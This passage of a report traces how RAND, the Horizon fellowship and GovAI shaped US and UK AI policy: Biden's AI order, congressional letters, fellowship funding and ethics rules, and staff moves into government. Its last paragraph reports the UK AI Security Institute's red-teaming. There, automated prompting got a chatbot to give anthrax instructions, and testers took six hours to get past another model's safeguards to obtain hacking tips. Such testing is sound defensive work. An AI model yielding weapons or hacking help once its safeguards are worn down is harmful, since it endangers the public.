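In mid-December 2023, Politico published its investigation, titled *Think Tank Tied to Tech Billionaires Played Key Role in Biden's AI Order*. Senator Ted Cruz drew on it in a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published the following September. According to the letter, Politico reported that a senior information scientist at RAND and other staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4, which contains the reporting duties. RAND's spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some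 provisions.

Politico and the spokesperson could both be right if RAND sent a good deal of text early on and officials then cut and rewrote it. But their accounts conflict over how much of the final wording came from RAND, and that can't be settled without the drafts, which neither side is known to have published. RAND agrees that it made recommendations on provisions of the order.

Cruz goes further than either account. He tells Matheny, "You openly admitted that RAND assisted the White House in drafting" the order. But Matheny made the reported remark at an internal meeting, and he did not mention drafting.

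Cruz's most interesting evidence is testimony that Jeff Alstott, who directed RAND's technology and security policy centre, gave to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. Cruz says the order contains all six of Alstott's recommendations. Alstott testified less than six weeks before Biden signed the order, when much of such a long document had probably taken shape. He may have persuaded the White House, he may have been recommending in public what RAND had already suggested to officials in private, or he and the officials may have arrived at the same ideas separately. The six matches are good evidence that RAND and the White House thought alike, but they don't show who influenced whom.

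Cruz's letter is wrong or overstated in places. It calls Matheny a current trustee of Anthropic, though Matheny had stepped down nine months earlier. It describes Open Philanthropy as "the charitable arm" of AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company ran it. It also says the order let officials monitor every company developing "an AI model", ignoring the order's computing threshold. Its figure of $16 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 is correct, and slightly more accurate than the $15.5 million in some press reports.

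Cruz mainly argued that the administration was using AI safety as a new way to censor Americans. He pointed to RAND's contracts with the Department of Homeland Security for research on misinformation. The department awarded the first in September 2021, while Matheny was at the White House, and the second in June 2022, the month he left. Section 4 of the order included work on labelling AI-generated content, which relates to speech, but the duties that Politico connected with RAND mostly concerned weapons, cyberattacks and the security of the models.

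Cruz asked RAND to explain its role and identify the staff who had worked on the order. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024) lists his other requests, which included records of every meeting between RAND and federal employees from June to November 2023. Those records could have settled much of the dispute over the drafts. But Cruz was the committee's senior minority-party member and couldn't by himself compel RAND to produce them. He became chairman in January 2025, the same month President Trump repealed the order.

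### The House Science Committee and the NIST award

Members of the House Science Committee raised a narrower objection in the same week as Politico's story. The order had given much of the work on testing AI to NIST, the federal agency that sets measurement standards, and NIST was setting up the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) to do it. On 14 December 2023, six members wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. They were the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and the Republican and Democratic leaders of two subcommittees, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023).

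The six members wanted to know how the institute would choose which outside organisations to fund. Press reports said it had already engaged two, and commentators suspected that RAND was one of them. The letter did not name RAND, but DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) notes that its complaint about AI research that makes claims without evidence or skips peer review linked to a RAND report on biological attacks. COSSA's *Congressional Leaders Seek Clarity and Commitment in NIST AI Safety Research Funding*, a summary by an association of social scientists, says the letter also criticised the whole field for citing itself and lacking rigorous critique.

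The RAND report was an early account of an experiment on whether chatbots help people plan such attacks. In it, RAND warned that the models "could assist" in planning one. The full results, which RAND published in January 2024, showed no statistically significant difference between the plans of teams that had used a chatbot and those of teams that had only the internet. The lawmakers were therefore right that the early warning went beyond the evidence. RAND published these results even though they gave its donors less reason for alarm, which counts against the idea that donors decide what its researchers find.

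The award seems not to have gone ahead, though the evidence is indirect. RAND's list of funders for fiscal 2025 includes every sponsor whose active projects total at least $100,000. The only Commerce Department agency on it is NOAA, the weather and oceans agency, although NIST is also part of the department. NIST may have made a smaller award, or one that ended before October 2024, but a substantial partnership would probably have been listed.

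Two of the letter's signatories, Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte, still supported the institute and asked for another $10 million for it two months later, with Lofgren's support, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, 2024). They wanted NIST to fund AI safety research by the same competitive and scientific standards as other federal research.

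### Where technical help ends

RAND says that it does not "advocate for specific policies or political outcomes" and that evidence alone guides its research, whoever pays. It also regularly makes recommendations, as Alstott did to the Senate, and CAST lists developing "specific legal and policy options" among its tasks. RAND presumably sees a difference between giving officials options when they ask and campaigning for one of them. That distinction is workable because officials often ask outside specialists for draft wording and remain responsible for what they sign.

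The distinction is harder to apply to a number such as 10^26. Calculating how much computing power a model needs is a technical job, but choosing 10^26 instead of 10^25 decides which companies have to report. An official who can't do the calculation may struggle to question the choice. No public record shows who chose the threshold, but if RAND supplied it, its researchers made part of the policy, whether or not they thought of themselves as advocates.

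Critics also object to the source of RAND's funding. Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND came from its programme on risks from advanced AI, and Section 4 of the order dealt with those risks. The funder's aims matched the order more closely than they matched the chip controls, since it had warned against chasing technological superiority. RAND could reply that Matheny was working on these risks long before the gifts, and that the foundation backed him because of that work. This is probably true, but it doesn't fully answer the critics, because a foundation can shape policy by funding people who already share its concerns so that they are available when the White House needs help.

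Matheny's seat on Anthropic's trust made matters worse. The trustees had no financial stake and the order burdened Anthropic, so it is difficult to see what the company gained directly. Cruz argued that the order protected established companies by discouraging newcomers. The reporting threshold weakens his argument, because a start-up training a smaller general-purpose model had nothing to report. Even so, Matheny left the trust only after the order was issued.

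A more practical complaint concerns secrecy. Federal agencies normally publish their draft regulations and the comments that companies and think tanks send in. The White House can write an executive order without doing either. A press investigation revealed RAND's part in the order, and Congress was still asking for details almost a year later. If the White House had listed the outside organisations that supplied text, much of the dispute about RAND would have been unnecessary.

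Even without RAND, the White House would probably have asked for some reporting. In July 2023 it had persuaded leading AI companies to promise to test their models and share information about the risks. RAND's help is more likely to have affected the details, such as the thresholds and what companies had to disclose. That would still be real influence, because those details determined how much the government would learn.

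### After the repeal

In April 2024 two RAND researchers warned that the order "could be overturned by a new president" and suggested that Congress consider more permanent laws. Cruz quoted this in his letter as a sign that RAND wanted more regulation. Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Alondra Nelson, who had led Biden's science office, objected in *CAP's Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*, published by the Center for American Progress. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make companies report every quarter, but had not finished it when Biden left office.

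The repeal ended the federal duty to report, but CAISI still tests models from companies that take part voluntarily. California's 2025 AI safety law uses the same computing threshold as the order, applying to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

In June 2026 Trump signed his own order on the security of advanced AI, which lets national security agencies test the most powerful models "in a voluntary and timely manner", as Mahmood (2026) approvingly wrote in *AFPI Responds to New AI EO*. Third Way (2026), a centrist think tank, complained that presidents had made and scrapped the rules for frontier models several times since 2023 "simply by the stroke of a pen". CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reported that the White House had delayed the order and softened an earlier draft, which supported the view that technology executives now have "astonishing sway" over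 the executive branch. If so, the companies have more say over the wording of such orders than any research organisation.

RAND itself has done well. Matheny was still in charge in May 2026, when he appointed a new head of its national security division, according to RAND (2026). Its funders in fiscal 2025 included the National Security Agency, the Pentagon's AI office and the State Department's envoy for emerging technology. In July 2026 the Pentagon gave one of RAND's research centres a task order worth up to $452.5 million, according to GovCon Wire's *RAND NDRI Lands $452M WHS Task Order for Defense Research & Analysis*. The Pentagon committed no money at the time, but the order suggests that RAND's work for Biden had not made it unwelcome in Trump's Washington.

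RAND's research on AI has also become more ambitious. In September 2026 CAST published a paper on American strategy for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence published a paper in March arguing that governments should aim above all for a society that can absorb shocks from AI and recover. RAND (2026) says the centre started that project itself and paid for it with gifts and operating income.

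## Paid fellows in Congress and federal agencies

While RAND's staff advised the White House from outside, Open Philanthropy, one of RAND's main donors, was also paying for specialists to work in the offices that write and carry out AI policy. It funded them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the Washington nonprofit that runs the Horizon Fellowship for experts in AI and biotechnology. A senator's office that takes a Horizon fellow gets expertise it could not otherwise afford, but critics of Horizon suspect that the donor benefits too.

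### From application to office

Applications for the 2027 cohort were due by 30 August 2026, according to a Binghamton University notice to students. Applicants answer written questions, sit interviews, give references and do a short paid work test. They don't need policy experience, and past fellows include historians and doctors as well as engineers.

Successful applicants train part-time and online from January to March while keeping their jobs. They learn how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who already do this work. In April and May they look for a host. Horizon makes introductions and helps with applications and interviews, but the fellow decides which offices to approach. Most fellows get several offers, and nearly all find a place. They typically start in the summer.

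| Level | Typical experience | First term | Base salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | 6 months | $78,000 |
| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | 12 months | $130,000 |
| Senior fellow | 12 years or more | 12 months | $190,000 or more |

Horizon adds $17,000 in place of benefits and $3,000 for professional development, and a fellow may be able to serve a second term. Horizon pays fellows, but their hosts supervise and direct all of their work. Most of the criticism is about whether this separation is meaningful.

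Horizon's first two cohorts had 15 and 20 fellows, according to *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It has since grown to more than 80 fellows, with another 35 joining in 2026, its largest cohort so far, according to *Senior Program Associate*, its job advertisement on MisuJob.

Horizon says that over 90% of its alumni have gone on to full-time jobs "in policy and government". That phrase can cover think-tank jobs, so the figure doesn't show how many stayed in government. TechCongress, an older scheme that puts technologists in congressional offices, had placed 130 fellows by December 2025, and 35 of them had become full-time congressional staff, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). Its founder, Travis Moore, says that two-thirds of its graduates move into public service or nonprofits (Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes*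 (2026)).

Even a precise number would be weak evidence of what a fellowship changes, because applicants already want to work in policy. In *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, the charity evaluator Founders Pledge rated Horizon as one of the best bets in its field, but thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers.

### Why outside money is legal

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, under which Georgetown lent Ben Buchanan to the White House, allows Horizon to pay people who work in federal agencies. OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, the federal personnel office's guide to the scheme, lists the possible lenders as state and local governments, universities, tribal governments, federally funded research centres and "other eligible organizations". A nonprofit such as Horizon would belong in the last group. USGS's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) Mobility Program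 Guidance* describes how the US Geological Survey certifies such bodies.

The agency and the fellow's home organisation need a written agreement under the rules in the Federal Register's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006). The agency can pay all, part or none of the cost, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement*. A nonprofit with donor funding can therefore lend an agency a specialist for free.

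Borrowed staff still face limits on conflicts of interest and later employment. The Partnership for Public Service's *IPA Guidebook* (2024) covers these limits and financial disclosure. Under older federal guidance, agencies were also not supposed to use these assignments to help people change careers, which Horizon openly wants its fellows to do.

Each chamber's own ethics rules are a more useful guide to fellows in Congress than the 1970 act, which press reports usually cite for them too. The Senate Select Committee on Ethics (2021) tells office administrators that a fellow may be someone whom an outside body, "e.g., a foundation", sponsors to work in the Senate. The programme must mainly benefit the fellow's education and not mainly be a way of getting the office's work done. The supervising senator judges whether it meets that test. Horizon's fellows learn a great deal, but Horizon also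 advertises them as supplying knowledge that the government lacks, so a strict senator might doubt that its programme qualifies.

### The conflict rules and their enforcement

A rule in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* requires supervisors to report on anyone who works in the Senate for more than four weeks on outside pay. Reports are due when the person starts, at the end of each quarter and when the person leaves, and must state who is paying and how much. Full-time fellows who stay longer than 90 days also sign an agreement to follow the Senate's code of conduct.

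In 2021, fellows paid at least $132,552 also had to disclose their finances. Horizon's senior fellows will have to do so, but its ordinary fellows will earn a base salary just below that threshold and may be exempt unless the Senate counts their stipends.

Both chambers restrict what fellows can work on. Senate fellows must avoid issues that touch the interests of "the individual company or industry providing such funding", according to *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog that has campaigned on this subject since 2016. Under the House Ethics Manual, quoted in POGO's *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, offices should not give fellows duties that bring "any direct or indirect benefit to the sponsoring organization".

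These rules fit companies well but foundations less well. A fellow paid for by an oil firm, for example, could not work on drilling permits. But a foundation sells nothing and may only want Congress to take a danger seriously. Nobody seems to have ruled on whether success for a donor's cause counts as a "benefit" to the donor.

Enforcement is weak. In testimony published as *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, Tim Stretton of POGO told a House committee that the House kept no records on fellows. The Senate's forms were public, but only on paper in an office on Capitol Hill. POGO reviewed 2,014 of them, dating back to 1988, and found that about 16% of the report forms didn't name the source of the fellow's pay. In a later batch, mostly from 2016 to 2018, the figure was about 14%. POGO also checked one programme's alumni list against the Senate's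 files and found no paperwork for 76% of the alumni who had worked there.

Stretton didn't want Congress to end fellowships. POGO had run its own from 2018 to 2019, and it made fellows promise not to work on anything that would benefit POGO. It also talked to them only about matters such as pay and administration. Stretton called this approach "the gold standard".

### Politico's investigation

Horizon was little known until October 2023, when it became the main subject of Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The report appeared while Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was preparing AI legislation with Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed that the government license advanced AI developers. His fellow had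 come straight from OpenAI.

Politico counted more than a dozen AI fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy paid. Current and former fellows worked at the defence, homeland security and state departments, the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, RAND and CSET. Politico alleged that this network was pushing Washington to focus on AI's long-term dangers, and that this focus could crowd out rules on present harms and help companies with ties to the funder.

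Stretton told Politico that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress to potentially write new laws and regulations", and he called this a conflict of interest. He thought fellows should not work on any issue where their funder has specific policy interests. This is stricter than the Senate's wording, which mentions only companies and industries. He was also loose in describing the funder as the AI industry, since Open Philanthropy is a foundation. But the charge had some basis, because Moskovitz had a stake in Anthropic and Luke Muehlhauser, one of the foundation's programme officers, was on Anthropic's board.

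David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, objected more to the lack of openness. He asked readers to imagine AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, using an arm's-length foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and that its fellows held varied views on them. He also said it did not direct anyone to a particular office. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said that Horizon's founders had at first worked as consultants to the foundation, until they could pay fellows themselves, and that even then the foundation took no active part in choosing or placing fellows.

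Politico then cited an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also promised "ideological diversity" and did not require any particular worldview. Zwetsloot's denial is probably accurate, but a programme that looks for people interested in catastrophic risks doesn't need to ask what they believe about them, because people who have spent years studying engineered pandemics or runaway AI usually think the subject deserves attention.

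Young's office said its fellow worked mostly on biotechnology. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow, whom the committee had since hired, had worked largely on CHIPS and Science Act policy. Blumenthal's spokesperson wouldn't say whether the former OpenAI employee was helping with the licensing plan.

### Export controls and the 2025 coverage

In autumn 2025 the Washington Examiner reported on the fellows again, focusing more on chips than on extinction. It counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and others at the defence and commerce departments and the White House. The conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken fellows.

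The Examiner found its best evidence on Horizon's own website. One fellow had worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Both then received offers to stay in government.

Senator Jim Banks had also hosted a fellow. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips, and senators added it to their version of the annual defence bill. Banks's office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with it. Banks may well have wanted such a law regardless of the fellow, as many Republicans who worry about China do. Horizon said that "fellows' work is entirely driven by their host organization", and a source close to the institute said that some fellows were sceptical of export controls and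 of effective altruism.

The Examiner has since extended the charge beyond fellowships to organisations that publish warnings about AI (Crozier, 2026, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*).

### Testing the argument about a shared funder

The critics' case is broader than any one fellow's conduct. It runs roughly as follows:

1. One foundation pays for the fellows, for the policy centres and for much of the research that officials read.
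2. That foundation cares most about certain risks, above all catastrophic ones.
3. The people it pays carry this preference into laws and rules.
4. Congress has little attention to spare, so other concerns, such as biased systems and lost privacy, get less of it.

In 2023, one foundation paid for most of this. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, and Good Ventures gave $11.8 million that year. The same donors supplied most of CSET's money and made large gifts to RAND. Horizon's funding since then is harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable as the largest gifts for 2024. Both manage donor-advised funds, through which a donor recommends a gift and the fund reports it under its own name, so the money could have come from Moskovitz or from people unconnected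 to him. Horizon says that its "many donors" span the ideological spectrum. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked him in 2023 what share of the funding came from Open Philanthropy.

Hardly anyone disputes that the foundation gives priority to certain risks. Levine defended it by saying that it also funds many people working on AI policy who "don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks". That counts in its favour, but doesn't show how the foundation divides its money between people who share those concerns and people who don't.

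The evidence that fellows carry the preference into policy is mostly circumstantial. People who run fellowships believe that staff matter. Moore told Congress that "personnel is policy" in TechCongress' *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021). Open Philanthropy advertised that fellows would be "drafting legislation", and photographs showed two of them inside a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. Fellows can also have a real effect, as when Victoria Houed, whom TechCongress placed in the House Speaker's office, helped write an antitrust report on digital markets.

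Yet Houed also told Roll Call that rank, committee seats and years of service count for more in Congress than good ideas. Fellows have none of these. The fellow and the office also choose each other, so a senator who already wants AI rules is likely to pick someone who knows about them, and the two will agree whoever is paying. Showing that the money mattered would require finding a clause that an office adopted only because of its fellow, and neither Politico nor the Examiner identified one.

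Politico's clearest example of lobbying for catastrophic-risk rules involved someone who was not a fellow. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. A RAND spokesperson explained that the plan wasn't final. Senator Mitt Romney said Alstott's testimony that September helped to frighten him. Legislation was slow to follow. Two House members released a framework for governing frontier models in June 2026, and it was still a draft, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*.

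The claim that other concerns lose attention came mainly from Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Venkatasubramanian feared that Congress would give AI "one shot" and then move on. RAND's spokesperson replied that analysts could discuss both kinds of risk at once. Congress was still writing AI bills in 2026, including one to make chatbots verify users' ages, and lawmakers in 48 states introduced 1,346 bills that year. So far, this supports the spokesperson on the amount of attention AI receives. It doesn't show that bias and privacy received their fair share, and nobody has measured how much they would have received without the fellows.

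Critics often add that AI companies benefit from these fellowships. Raji argued that licensing would entrench the few firms able to comply. Levine replied that rules on frontier models would burden those firms most and spare small ones. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing, which counts against the theory that fellows were serving Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic shares back into philanthropy. Companies can also influence policy more directly by lobbying. Lazzaro (2023) noted in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. By comparison, Open Philanthropy spent about $3 million on Horizon's first cohort.

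### Other ways to supply experts

Zwetsloot and Levine both defended Horizon by pointing to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has brought scientists to Congress since the 1970s. AAAS works with about 30 partner societies, many of which choose and pay their own fellows, according to Hobnob Blog's *Fellowships and Internships in Washington, DC*. The American Physical Society (APS) offers $88,992 a year (APS's *Congressional Science Fellowship*), and the engineers' association IEEE-USA offers $95,000 (IEEE-USA's *General Information*). AAAS runs a two-week orientation for the APS fellows, who then interview with offices much as Horizon's fellows do.

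The AAAS and Horizon fellowships are similar but funded differently. Many societies pay for AAAS fellows, so no single donor's priorities can shape the whole cohort. Each society still has interests, and a physicist on an APS stipend might well work on research budgets. The arrangement can also hide who is paying. Stretton described a Senate fellow whose paperwork named AAAS as the source of the money when IEEE-USA, which exists partly to recommend policies, was paying. Horizon is more exposed to criticism because it specialises in a few technologies and relied on one dominant donor as it grew, though it is more open about its funding than that fellow was.

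Another scheme places no one in government, which avoids the problem of who employs the fellow. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) introduces the latest group in an AI safety fellowship, chosen from 3,700 applicants. The fellows develop detailed proposals, for example on how the government should evaluate frontier models or protect against biological threats, and must then persuade officials from outside. They are openly advocates, so an official who reads a proposal knows to check it. But they aren't there when an office rewriting a bill needs someone who understands the subject.

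Congress could also hire more experts itself, which would make the dispute over donors less important. Zwetsloot told Politico that he hoped for a day when programmes like his "are no longer necessary". That day looks distant. Irwin (2026) reported in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* that no House member appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Moran, a Texas Republican, was recruiting the first, but he also called the post a fellowship.

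Congress once had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports before Republicans abolished it in the 1990s. The office cost $22 million a year at the end, and Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that an equivalent today would need closer to $100 million. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks privately funded fellowships do some good, but asks why Congress relies on outsiders for brainpower when it "can just hire it itself". He says voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians will argue for more.

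## The Centre for the Governance of AI, the UK government and the EU code of practice

GovAI trains people for government, as Horizon does, but also does its own research and directly advises governments and some of the AI companies they regulate. It has worked most closely with officials in London and Brussels. One of its first leaders became the British prime minister's adviser on AI. Its founder is now a senior manager at Google DeepMind, and its policy director helped write the code of practice that companies such as Google can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act.

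### From Oxford to London

GovAI dates its work from 2016, two years before Allan Dafoe set up the centre at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Ben Garfinkel, its director, recalls that the most impressive AI systems of the time were "more or less toys", good at Go and Atari games. The centre left the university in 2021 but was not yet a separate legal entity. It relied for its legal status and administration on its fiscal sponsor, Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several projects linked to effective altruism.

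That arrangement ended in 2024, when the centre set up an American charity with a British subsidiary, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). GovAI therefore calls 2025 its first full year of independence, four years after it left Oxford. Leaving early turned out well, because Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024 after a long dispute in which the philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring.

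In April 2025 GovAI moved its main office to King's Cross in central London, to be closer to policymakers and to a larger pool of recruits. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, spoke at an event there that November, as did the prime minister's AI adviser and a Google DeepMind researcher. The panel included a member of Anthropic's policy staff and Henry de Zoete, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. A year later de Zoete was one of the AI Security Institute's two directors.

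The centre has grown quickly, as its last two reports and GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) show.

| Year | Spending | Full-time staff at year end | Fellowship applications | Three-month fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $3.9 million | about 20 | 670 | 24 |
| 2024 | $6.07 million | 30 | 9,700 | 36 |
| 2025 | $11.9 million | 40 | 18,000 | 74 or 81 |

GovAI reports 74 fellows for 2025 in Garfinkel's opening note but 81 in the chapter on training. The larger figure matches the 125% growth GovAI reports from 36 fellows in 2024, so 74 may be an earlier count or may leave some people out. On either figure, GovAI received more than 200 applications for each place. Applications rose fourteenfold in 2024 alone, and many were probably casual.

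About 60% of the 2025 spending went on staff, including the fellows' pay. Another 20% went on offices and equipment, and the rest on contractors, events and travel. Fitting out the London office was a one-off cost, so some of the increase should not recur.

GovAI lists Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy as its funders for 2025, along with many people who gave through two donation websites. It does not publish how much each gave. In spring 2024 it expected a new grant from Coefficient Giving to cover most of its costs for two years, so that foundation probably still paid for a large part of GovAI's work in 2025.

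GovAI has wanted more donors for some time. It planned to hire a full-time fundraiser in 2024 and announced the same plan for 2025, but nobody on its current staff list, *Team*, has that title. The other two large funders belong to the same small network. Most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first investment round. Michael Aird, who runs Longview's AI programme, is a GovAI affiliate.

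### Fellowships, scholar posts and secondments

GovAI's main training programme is a three-month fellowship. Each fellow carries out a research project with a supervisor, attends seminars and meets people who work in the field. In 2025 GovAI ran two groups in London, starting in January and July, and its first in Washington, starting in October. It planned to take about 100 fellows in 2026, including some who would train in communications, fundraising or running programmes instead of doing research.

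GovAI reports that about 60% of its former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish. Most of the rest are in graduate study, temporary posts or other fields. In GovAI's 2024 survey of alumni, the average respondent thought the fellowship had brought their career forward by a year and raised their future impact by 50%, though people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise.

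Former GovAI fellows have gone to the UK technology department, the EU AI Office and the US Commerce Department. Others work for RAND, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. At least one joined the AI Now Institute, a New York research group much more hostile to the big AI companies than GovAI. GovAI does not give how many went to each kind of employer, so its lists don't show whether it trains more future regulators or company staff.

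GovAI's research scholars stay for a year, and in 2025 it supported 15 of them, working on subjects ranging from national security to the technical side of regulation. Lennart Heim, for example, came to GovAI as a fellow with limited experience, became a scholar and then a staff researcher, and specialised in governing AI through control of computing power. Within about two years, by GovAI's account, officials were regularly asking for his advice. He then left for RAND to lead a team working on similar questions. Scholars from 2024 and 2025 went to the EU AI Office, the AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

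Scholars who want experience of government can also go on secondment. GovAI began lending people to the UK technology department in 2023, when the department was creating the AI Safety Institute and preparing the first global AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park. GovAI later lent staff to the institute too.

The two scholars were at the OECD while it was working with GovAI on a survey about thresholds, the points at which an AI system becomes too risky to release without further precautions. Most of the experts who responded agreed that companies should not set thresholds alone. Because the OECD was GovAI's research partner as well as the scholars' host, it is hard to say which organisation was advising the other.

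GovAI also teaches officials while they stay in their jobs. Sixteen people finished its part-time online policy course in 2025, and it planned a version for staff of the US Congress and federal agencies in autumn 2026. Offices pay nothing for the course and give up only their employees' time. Because these employees already work for the government, the course avoids the disputes over outside pay that Horizon's fellowships have caused.

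### Where Jade Leung and Allan Dafoe went

Jade Leung wrote a doctorate on AI governance at Oxford and helped to found GovAI, where she was head of research and partnerships (GovAI, *Jade Leung*). After almost three years at GovAI, she joined OpenAI in 2021 as a policy adviser and rose to governance lead. She moved to the British government in October 2023, according to UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to Prime Minister* (2025). She became chief technology officer of its new AI Safety Institute.

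In August 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, made Leung his AI adviser. She replaced Matt Clifford, who had left for personal reasons (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). Clifford called her "a major upgrade on the last AI adviser". She split her time between the new role and her existing job at the institute. According to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*, she reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

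Leung no longer holds either post, although GovAI's website still lists both. She stepped back at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She is now the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham set up in July under Lord Vallance. The Cabinet Office announced the taskforce in *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) as a way of putting AI at the centre of government. Leung has also taken a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution, which again attaches her to a university policy centre.

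Her old job in Downing Street was still vacant three weeks later. According to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), which cites the Guardian, Burnham wanted an adviser on frontier AI, AI in public services and the threat to jobs for new graduates.

In 2025 the press introduced Leung as a former OpenAI manager and mostly gave GovAI little space. This was reasonable, since she had spent about two years at OpenAI and joined the government directly from there. GovAI probably helped her get the OpenAI job, which probably helped her get the government one. Her career is therefore evidence for both routes into government, through policy centres and through companies, but their effects cannot be separated.

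It is also hard to say which decisions she changed. Burnham said that Britain was "better prepared" thanks to her. Narayan credited her with building the institute, securing an AI deal with Ukraine and setting up AI Growth Zones, areas where the government wants companies to build data centres. Ministers tend to praise departing advisers, so this is weak evidence of influence. The claim about the institute is the most convincing, because she was one of its most senior staff from its first weeks, when little had been set up.

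Dafoe moved to DeepMind in 2021, the year GovAI left Oxford, and is now the company's senior director of frontier strategy and governance. He stayed on GovAI's advisory board until 2024, as did Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, GovAI's largest funder.

Both left in 2024, when GovAI replaced the advisory board with a formal board of directors. Two academics, Jeffrey Ding and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, joined former OpenAI directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. GovAI says it vetted dozens of candidates. None of the directors it currently lists works for an AI company or one of GovAI's main funders.

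GovAI staff have continued to move to AI companies. Anne le Roux, who helped set up GovAI as an independent organisation, joined Anthropic in early 2023 as chief of staff to its president. Emma Bluemke, who had run research management at GovAI and built up its fellowship, later joined Anthropic to create new programmes. Four of GovAI's roughly 26 outside affiliates, including Dafoe, work at Google DeepMind.

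### Who works at the AI Security Institute

GovAI's people are a small part of the institute that Leung helped to build. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article from May 2026 carried by The Indian Express, describes a staff of roughly 100, a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers. They came from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The institute had about 250 people in August 2025, so the figure of 100 may cover only its researchers.

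The AI Security Institute's mix of staff reflects its work, which requires technical skills that three months at a policy centre would not provide. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old computer scientist who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco, leads a team that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses. The team sent one chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. It also took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips. The institute passes such results to the companies, which try to fix the problem and report back.

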